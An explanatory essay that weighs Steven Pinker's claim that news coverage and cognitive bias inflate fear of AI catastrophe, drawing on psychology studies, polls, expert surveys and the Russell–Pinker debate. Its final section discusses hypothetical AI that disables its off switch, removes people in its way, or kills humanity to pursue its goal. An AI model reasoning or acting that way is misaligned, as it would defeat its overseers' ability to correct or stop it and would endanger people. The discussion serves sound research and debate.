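# Steven Pinker's claim that news and cognitive bias inflate fear of AI catastrophe

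## Pinker's argument that fear of catastrophe is inflated

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who studies language and the mind and writes bestselling books for general readers. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argued that violence has declined over history. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he made a similar case for health, wealth, safety, knowledge and happiness, and asked why so few people believe it. In a chapter titled "Progressophobia", he attributed their disbelief partly to the news and partly to cognitive bias. In a later chapter, "Existential threats", he applied the same explanation to people who warn that a catastrophe, such as one caused by artificial intelligence (AI), will wipe out these gains.

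### The basic terms

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman coined the term *availability heuristic* for the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit usually works. In *The World Might Not Be As Disastrous As We Think It Is*, an excerpt from the progress chapter, Pinker grants that a city dweller can reasonably guess that pigeons outnumber orioles without counting either. The habit fails when something is easy to remember for a reason other than frequency. People rank tornadoes above asthma as a cause of death, though tornadoes kill about 50 Americans a year and asthma more than 4,000.

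*Negativity bias* is the tendency to notice and remember bad things more than equally strong good things, and to give them more weight. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Wielding data against doom and gloom*, Pinker said that criticism hurts more than praise emboldens. A teacher who reads thirty kind evaluations and a cruel one will probably go home thinking about the cruel one.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A plague or war that civilization recovers from, even a severe one, is not an existential catastrophe.

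A *subjective probability* is a number expressing how confident someone is, as when a man says he is 90 percent sure he locked the front door. It differs from a frequency counted from repeated events, which an insurer uses when it predicts from past repair records that two cars in a hundred will need repairs next year.

### From the news to a number

Pinker's argument can be reconstructed as six steps, though he never lists them. The first four come from the chapter on progress and the last two from the chapter on existential threats.

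1. News reports sudden bad events and misses slow improvement. Pinker, in *Correct For the Media's Negativity Bias*, calls bad things "sudden and newsworthy" and good things "gradual and boring". No reporter broadcasts live from a country where war has not broken out.
2. Vivid events are easy to recall, so people who follow the news overestimate how common such events are.
3. Bad events weigh more in the mind than good ones, which tilts the overall picture further.
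4. Alarm earns commentators a reputation for seriousness. Quartz's *Knee-jerk cynicism is a failure of critical reasoning* reproduces a passage in which Pinker writes that intellectuals "can attain instant gravitas" by presenting an unsolved problem as the symptom of a sick society.
5. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. A probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for an event that has never happened is therefore only a readout of the assessor's confidence.
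6. These readouts tend to run high, because the two biases and the market for gravitas act on the people who produce them.

The early steps of Pinker's argument concern things that can be counted, so people's beliefs can be checked against the data. In almost every year from 1992 through 2015, a majority of Americans told pollsters that crime was rising, while the rate of violent crime plummeted. How well the psychology holds up in general depends on the studies of news and bias. For human extinction, there is no such record to check and there are no memories to draw on, so Pinker appeals to imagination instead. He writes that people judge small probabilities badly and imagine scenarios instead. Two scenarios that are equally easy to picture may then seem equally probable, and the more ways people can picture things going wrong, the higher their estimate that something will. Hollywood supplies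 many such scenarios, with more than 250 end-of-the-world films by his count.

This is a believable account of how filmgoers might come to fear robots, but it less obviously explains how a specialist estimates the probability of catastrophe, and the support for that part is thin. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential threats, checked the footnote to Pinker's claim that such estimates run high. It cites six pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* about terrorism and the statistics of rare, very large attacks. According to Torres, those pages mention neither the availability heuristic nor negativity bias, and one passage warns against dismissing worst-case scenarios. The sixth step, which matters most for AI, is therefore an inference from general psychology. It may be correct,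 but Pinker cites no measurement of it.

The biases may not all push in the same direction. Torres points to the observation selection effect, which arises because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Every observer therefore sees a past without one, however dangerous the world has been. Pinker's own chapter on progress describes another possible example. People think they are less likely than average to suffer a divorce, a layoff or an accident, and become pessimistic only when asked about society. A catastrophe that kills everyone would be both a personal and a societal misfortune, and Pinker's argument gives no way to tell whether optimism or pessimism would prevail.

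Pinker aims his point about readouts at "highly improbable events", with examples running from 0.01 down to 0.00001. Torres objects that specialists often give far higher figures, and cites an informal survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 percent. Pinker could answer that 19 percent is the kind of inflated number he means. But if every such number only expresses a degree of confidence, so does his description of these events as "highly improbable".

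### The Y2K bug

Pinker's main example of technical experts frightening themselves is the Y2K bug. In the early decades of computing, when storage was expensive, programmers often saved space by writing years with two digits. As 2000 approached, computer scientists warned that old programs would mistake it for 1900 and crash. Predictions came to include planes falling from the sky and missiles launching from their silos, and the world spent about $100 billion on reprogramming.

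In an adaptation of the existential-threats chapter for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, Pinker recalls that he was in New Zealand when the year 2000 began, and that nothing happened and his telephone still worked. His stronger evidence is that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either. He then calls annihilation by AI a twenty-first-century version of the Y2K bug.

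Pinker's source for the Y2K episode, a short *New York Times* article with a documentary video, is less one-sided than he is. Torres found that the video's narrator reports a US Senate inquiry's conclusion that government and industry did avert a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. Pinker's comparison with those who did not prepare still has some weight, but how much depends on whether they relied on old software as heavily as the banks and utilities that paid for repairs, which he does not discuss. He draws a modest lesson from Y2K, writing that it does not show that all warnings of catastrophe are false alarms, only that people are vulnerable to "techno-apocalyptic delusions".

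### What a false alarm costs

Pinker argues that excess worry does harm in three ways. He is responding to the obvious objection that if the stakes are extinction, some unnecessary precautions seem a minor burden.

Pinker argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2018), who writes from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, thinks these examples support the argument poorly. He notes that Pinker regards nuclear weapons as a serious problem and presumably does not want people to stop discussing them. Talk of gradual disarmament should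 not start an arms race the way panic about one hostile state might. Some warnings about AI could likewise be more dangerous than others.

Pinker also argues that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower, and anxiety", and that exotic scenarios compete for it with climate change and nuclear war. Experiments can test whether worry really behaves like a budget. Freitas-Groff objects that the argument begs the question, because resources spent on AI are wasted only if AI is not a serious risk, which is the point in dispute.

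Pinker considers fatalism the most harmful effect of inflated fear. He argues that people who conclude that humanity is finished have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future "looks grim so we have to focus on looking after ourselves".

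The survey, reported in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015), covered 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Pinker reports it accurately but leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret it. Among the pessimists, who gave the end of our way of life at least an even chance, 52 percent agreed with the statement he cites, compared with 42 percent of the other respondents. Respondents could agree with as many statements as they liked. Most pessimists were not ready to give up, as 79 percent of them also agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life", compared with 77 percent of the others.

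A different comparison in the survey would have supported Pinker's argument better. Among respondents who thought human extinction was at least 50 percent likely, 60 percent endorsed looking after ourselves, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Support for transforming our way of life hardly differed between the two groups. This is some evidence that expecting extinction is associated with withdrawal. But Randle and Eckersley asked about attitudes at a single time and did not observe behavior, so their figures cannot show that warnings cause people to withdraw.

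### The limit Pinker concedes

After listing the costs, Pinker limits his whole argument by adding that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real." A hypochondriac, for example, can still have cancer. Pinker's psychology of doom is a debunking explanation, which means it attributes a belief to causes unconnected with whether the belief is true. Such an explanation can be entirely right about why people hold the belief without showing that the belief is false.

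The six steps of the argument include no estimate of how much bias inflates fear of AI catastrophe. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and Pinker is right that bias has inflated the figure. If bias doubled it, the unbiased figure is 10 percent, which would still be an emergency. If bias multiplied it by a thousand, the unbiased figure is 0.02 percent, and other dangers deserve attention first.

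Debunking is legitimate when someone believes in a danger only because serious-looking people are alarmed. That person should trust the alarm less after learning that alarm makes people look serious. But once the alarmed people give reasons, those reasons need their own answer. Pinker knows this, and his conclusion about AI depends on a separate argument in the chapter, where he objects to the takeover scenarios themselves to show that the risk is small.

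Freitas-Groff argues that there is a careful, tempered case for AI safety that does not rely on cognitive biases. He cites a write-up by the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of such research, and describes people in the field as students of forecasting who know the standard errors and try to avoid them. He concedes that a common argument in earlier years relied on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but says that newer work, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that the probability is not so small. When he suggested in 2017 that researchers should do more to spread awareness of the risk, he met strong resistance from colleagues who feared hyperbole.

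The people in question may still reason badly. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that people can know about a bias and still have it, and his evidence about the community is one insider's impression. These doubts don't weaken his logical claim, because an argument can be sound regardless of what drew people to it.

### Torres's charges and Pinker's reply

Torres (2019) took the criticism to a wider public in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, an essay published in *Salon* that January. Torres accused Pinker of quoting people out of context and attacking straw men. Pinker had written of a "Robopocalypse", while the specialists Torres has in mind fear losing control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pinker had also set optimists against pessimists, though many of the people most worried about extinction expect a marvelous future if humanity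 survives.

Some of the people Pinker quoted supported Torres. Pinker quoted Eric Zencey as writing that "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking." Zencey, a political economist whom the book calls an engineer, told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context". It came from a 1988 essay about his youthful hope that the end of industrial society would bring something better, and he did not want readers to think he dismissed ecological collapse. Pinker also introduced his discussion of fatalism with the remark that humanity is "screwed", which came from Kai Bird's review of a book about nuclear weapons. Bird said he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable.

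The mathematician Olle Häggström sided with Torres two days later in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019). He recalled a 2017 panel in Brussels at which Pinker repeated a mistake about the goals of AI systems minutes after Häggström had explained it. Häggström was hardly neutral, since he had written a paper with Torres, which he disclosed.

Earlier that month, in *Enlightenment Wars*, a long answer to the book's critics, Pinker had dismissed AI that displaces humans as "a sci-fi fantasy". He replied to Torres's essay in an email that became public at the end of January. He wrote that the quotations were apt sayings and did not attribute any position to their authors. Zencey had also told him that apocalyptic thinking is seductive, while adding that this does not make it wrong, and Pinker had claimed only that it is seductive. This is a fair defense of the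 sentence, though a reader of the chapter would easily think Zencey agreed with him. Pinker also suggested that Torres was attacking the book because it threatened Torres's career. This again explains away a view by its supposed cause, and it does not fix the problems with the footnotes.

The most serious charge is that Pinker wrongly listed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among experts publicly skeptical that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Pinker defended the listing by pointing out that Russell, in the article at issue, writes that "there are reasons for optimism". The article is a short answer published by Edge, an online forum for scientists, about the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it. Just before the words Pinker quotes, Russell writes, "I don't think this is an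 easy problem in practice", and adds that nobody yet understands how much more dangerous small errors in machines' values will become as the machines grow more capable. Thinking the problem can be solved does not make Russell a skeptic about the threat. He told Torres that the characterization was incorrect, and Torres is right on this point.

Pinker's email contains a better argument than his defense of the list. He says that writers who fear AI imagine an outlandish machine without safeguards and then announce that safeguards are needed, as if engineers would otherwise leave them out. He argues that nobody would build a system with the single goal of making paperclips, whatever the other consequences, and points out that even his food processor has a safety guard.

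## Psychological studies and surveys of who fears AI

Pinker uses laboratory findings about memory to explain the probabilities that specialists give for human extinction. Psychologists have tested the early steps of this argument many times, but there is much less evidence for the later steps, which concern AI. Some of the same psychology predicts the opposite of what he claims.

### Memory, newspapers and bad news

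In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether R is more common as the first letter of English words or as the third. Most said the first. R is more common as the third, but words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park".

In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge how often various things kill. Eliezer Yudkowsky summarizes the results in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). People knew roughly which causes kill many and which kill few, but they greatly overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In 1979 Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely tracked the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). This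 is good evidence for Pinker's claim that news distorts judgments of frequency, although editors and readers may share a taste for dramatic deaths. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers that AI will probably destroy humanity, wrote about these studies ten years before Pinker published *Enlightenment Now*.

The evidence that people respond more strongly to negative news is also solid, though the effects can be small. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir (2019) measured skin conductance and heart rate while people in 17 countries watched television news. Bad news produced stronger reactions on average, but individuals varied widely. Upworthy, an early click-bait website, used to show randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. Robertson and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 105,000 of these headlines in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They found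 that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, for example from 1,000 clicks to about 1,023. That is enough to tempt editors who depend on clicks, but it doesn't show that negative news leads readers to expect catastrophe.

### Alarming news about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the most useful experiments on AI itself, three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks.

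The experiments show that alarming news makes people more afraid of AI, at least shortly after they read it. Pinker also claims that this fear is excessive, which the experiments cannot establish because an accurate warning would raise concern too.

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test Pinker's claim that worrying more about one danger leaves people less able to worry about others. They found no such trade-off. Participants who read the catastrophic headlines were as worried about present harms as other participants, and participants overall worried more about present harms than about extinction.

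The result for anxiety may not apply to money and official attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, interprets it as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. Pinker could therefore be right about resources, even though his claim about anxiety did badly in the one direct test.

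### The opposite prediction

Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the research on availability. He argued that because nobody remembers a human extinction, people who judge likelihood by what they remember are likely to underestimate its probability. He compared this to how people think about floods. People turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidized, and a 1962 study by Kates found that residents of flood plains treat the floods they have recently experienced as an upper limit on what can happen.

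In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener uses a similar idea to predict who worries. The public tends to worry more than experts about salient dangers that people have experienced, but Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes outside ordinary experience.

Pinker can reply that people with no memory of an AI catastrophe can still picture one from films. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'*, an article about storytelling in science communication, describes experiments that give this some support. People recalled more from stories with negative events than from stories with positive ones. When people passed a story along a chain, they made even its ambiguous events negative. But Yudkowsky points out that films usually end with the world saved, so they could just as easily teach people that somebody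 always stops the disaster in time.

Polls suggest that films are not the main influence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. About 17 percent have chosen AI or robots in YouGov's polling on this question. Hollywood has made many films about killer robots, yet people mostly pick dangers they know from history or the news. This is consistent with the availability heuristic, but it implies that the heuristic has reduced fear of AI relative to other fears.

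Other biases may lead people to underestimate the risk. Tversky and Kahneman found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 52 percent. Extinction could happen in many ways, so this error should lower estimates of its total probability.

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The same error could lead people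 to overestimate the probability of a vivid AI takeover story, which is close to Pinker's claim. It could also make them overconfident in a detailed story about why AI will be safe.

Overconfidence can also make estimates of risk too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were. When people gave odds of a million to one or higher that their answer was right, they were right only 90 percent of the time. As a rough rule, Yudkowsky suggests reading an expert's "million to one" as closer to 20 to 1, unless real data or a well-tested model supports it. The psychology therefore doesn't show whether a given estimate of AI risk is too high or too low.

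### What the public believes

A large minority of Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI ending humanity, but the share varies between surveys. In 2023, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 36 percent in a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, then 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025).

Other wordings produce larger numbers. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent said somewhat or very likely. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least 14 percent must have thought both likely. The two beliefs are not strictly contradictory, but the overlap suggests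 that many respondents will call almost any scenario likely once a pollster describes it.

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and a senior colleague put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. SmarterArticles also describes a POLITICO poll from that month, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity. Later in the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell from these two figures how much the warnings changed fear of extinction. Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March about daily life, and the answers had barely changed, with 53 percent now expecting AI to do more harm than good. Asked which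 worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI acting on its own, so much of the public's fear of AI is not fear of a takeover.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives slipped from 45 to 44 percent. Habits of memory that everyone shares would not by themselves explain this split, because they should raise fear in all political groups when the news gets worse. Different news diets or cues from politicians could explain it.

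None of these figures is a probability, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably tell a pollster that they are very concerned. When researchers ask the public for numbers, the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In surveys that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median public estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the way they asked. For the general public, Pinker seems right that a stated probability of extinction carries very little information.

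### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Specialists have at least thought about the subject before they answer a survey on it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version covered future AI advances in general, another covered humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third covered the next 100 years.

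The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They spent months trying to persuade one another. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one aim was to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run also agree about long-run dangers. The institute now also surveys a standing panel. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a lower bar than extinction.

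| Group | Outcome | Median estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Forecasting Research Institute |
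| Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The first two rows are the best evidence that Pinker's explanation applies to specialists. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so the second number should not be higher than the first. But the researchers who read about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Like the analysts who read about Poland, they seem to have found the more specific story more convincing.

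Selection may also inflate the experts' estimates. People who worry about AI have more reason to answer surveys about it, and 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case among people who chose to attend a discussion at Harvard. Before the discussion, their median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent.

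The institute checked the tournament's early results and found that superforecasters had been more mistaken than experts about AI progress. This weakens the support that their much lower estimate of the risk might lend to Pinker's argument, even though they practice avoiding the standard errors. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across all the settled questions, the two groups did about equally well, and a person's accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk. If bias were the main reason for high estimates, one might expect good short-term forecasters to give lower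 ones.

### News as an explanation of specialists' views

Experts are less gloomy about AI than the public, though they should be gloomy across the board if a general tilt toward bad news explained their estimates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42 percent of the public.

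A few weeks later, the institute asked the same panel how likely it was that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median probability was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and only 35 percent among the public. This matches the pattern Wiener predicted, though the event is far smaller than extinction. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative news drives the specialists' fears, because the public had the darkest general outlook but gave the lowest estimate for this specific disaster.

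Familiarity with the arguments may affect fear of AI more than headlines do. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would adopt similar instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

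Pinker could take this as support, since people who spend years reading about AI takeover will find it easy to imagine, and what is easy to imagine seems likely. But the arguments may also persuade people because they are good, or worried people may seek them out. Field's survey can't separate these explanations. An experiment might, by giving some experts the arguments in dry, abstract form and others a vivid story, and comparing their estimates.

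### How much bias would be needed

An estimate can be corrected for a bias of a given size by using odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist says 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that bias has multiplied the odds by five. Dividing by five gives odds of 1 to 45, or a probability of about 2.2 percent. Bias would have to have multiplied the odds by 111 for the corrected probability to be 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999.

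As a rough comparison with these factors, mentioning loss of control in the survey of AI researchers raised the median estimate from 5 to 10 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight. Even if bias among the experts explained that whole gap, correcting for it would lower a stated 10 percent only to about 1.4 percent.

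Some disagreements are much wider. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Bias would have to multiply the odds by about 208 to account for that difference. Nobody has shown that news or vivid imagery has an effect close to that size on people who study a question closely, so the two groups more likely disagree about AI itself.

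## Whether capable AI would pursue harmful goals

People who fear an AI takeover and people who dismiss it disagree about what a very capable machine would try to do. Pinker thinks it would have no reason to harm anyone. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and adds that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." A machine could therefore outthink every human without wanting to rule them.

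### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Pinker thinks people who fear AI are generalizing from a single species. Humans are clever and also like to dominate rivals and pile up resources, because natural selection is competitive and produced both traits together. He argues that engineers need not copy the second trait when they design an AI. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old comic strip, which barbecue themselves for people to eat.

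Some AI researchers agree with Pinker. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* quotes a 2019 article in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Tony Zador wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do.

Pinker's opponents accept the distinction between intelligence and goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell, whom Pinker had wrongly listed as a skeptic, gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

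Pinker's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate removes one bad reason to expect harm from AI. But if he is right, intelligence doesn't bring kindness either, so he still needs a reason to expect safety.

### Fetching the coffee

Russell argues that a machine can have reason to resist people without any drive to dominate them. In what he calls the *standard model* of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he says that such a machine will avoid shutdown as an instrumental goal, whatever its final goal is.

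Russell's usual example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It appears in his lecture slides and in an article for Scientific American. The illustration below uses invented numbers to show his reasoning.

1. The robot ranks its possible plans by how likely each is to end with the coffee delivered.
2. It predicts a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If nobody does, it succeeds 99 percent of the time.
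3. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent.
4. If it disables the switch before setting out, its chance is 99 percent.
5. The objective mentions only coffee, so nothing counts against disabling the switch, and the robot chooses that plan.

If there is any chance of shutdown, the robot still ranks disabling its off switch above leaving it working, as long as disabling it has no downside. This reasoning doesn't require the robot to fear death or want power. Russell summarizes it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." By the same reasoning, the robot would have a reason to remove anyone who might get in the way.

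Häggström had this argument in mind when he accused Pinker of repeating a mistake at the European Parliament's Brussels panel in October 2017. In *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* (2017), he writes that he explained how self-preservation could emerge in an intelligent machine without anyone programming it in, and that about 20 minutes later Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program in self-preservation at all costs. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), the Parliament's short record of the event, does not mention the exchange, so this is one annoyed participant's account. But Pinker's chapter, as adapted for *Popular Science* a few months later, doesn't address the argument either.

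Pinker did address it in a podcast conversation with Russell, transcribed in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He called the inference fallacious, pointing out that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet and that a bee that stings an intruder dies for its colony.

These examples refute the claim that every complex system protects itself at all costs, but Russell's argument doesn't require a claim that strong. His reasoning doesn't apply to an iPhone, because an iPhone doesn't rank plans. The bee fits his account quite well, since it gives up its life when that serves the colony. A coffee robot would also destroy itself if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee, though it usually isn't.

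Pinker's latest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025. In it, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because it finds humans "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. Even if this is wildly unlikely, the AI's motive is the same as the coffee robot's and doesn't involve a lust for power.

One weakness of the theory is that it describes an idealized planner with a fixed objective, and real AI systems may not work that way. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström calls the theory tentative and urges caution about its predictions, though he considers the criticisms far from conclusive.

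### A robot that leaves its switch alone

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, analyzes the choice such a robot faces. Russell (2019) gave a simple version of the analysis in a lecture.

Let U be the benefit to people of something the robot plans to do, with a negative U meaning harm. The robot doesn't know U, but it assumes that a human supervisor does. It has three options:

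- If it acts at once, the expected benefit is the average of U over all the possibilities, written E[U].
- If it switches itself off, the benefit is 0.
- If it waits, the human lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. The expected benefit is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than that of the other two options.

Suppose a robot estimates a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected benefit of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected benefit of 6, because the human blocks the harmful cases. The robot therefore does better by leaving its switch working.

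If the robot were certain that U is 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. If the human might also press the switch by mistake, waiting would be worse than acting, and the robot would again have a reason to avoid being switched off, like the coffee fetcher. So the result depends on the robot staying uncertain about U and on the human judging well.

Russell concedes that his approach can also fail. People's preferences change with experience, so a machine could gradually alter them to make them easier to satisfy, and he says nobody knows which changes would be acceptable.

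### The dam and the paperclips

Pinker objects to the value alignment problem on different grounds, calling its scenarios self-refuting. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. He argues that these scenarios assume designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a plain request. He says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself.

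But the machine doesn't have to misunderstand anything. The dam controller could know that the residents don't want to drown, and that its designers would be horrified if they did. If its objective covers only the water level, this knowledge doesn't change which action scores best. The machine can understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist can with a victim.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that it may well understand them, but they wouldn't count as problems under its objective.

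Pinker's two arguments are hard to combine because they rely on different definitions of intelligence. He argues that AI won't want to dominate us because intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. But his argument that AI won't flood the town assumes that intelligence includes acting on what people meant, which is already a goal. In the 2020 conversation, Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish.

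Müller and Cannon made a similar complaint in 2021, arguing that the case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the case holds up when the concept is examined carefully. The coffee robot example, at least, requires only intelligence in the narrow, instrumental sense and enough skill for the robot to achieve its goal.

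Pinker also objected that the scare stories always involve a single goal. He pointed out that even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter, because its designers cared about more than speed. Russell called this objection a "red herring". He argued that a machine that can trade off its goals, however many it has, is in effect following a single ranking of possible futures, and that the danger comes from whatever the ranking leaves out.

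People who list human values leave out the color of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but they would still be upset if a machine turned it orange. A powerful optimizer given such a list will keep changing something left off it, often to an extreme, if doing so even slightly improves something on the list.

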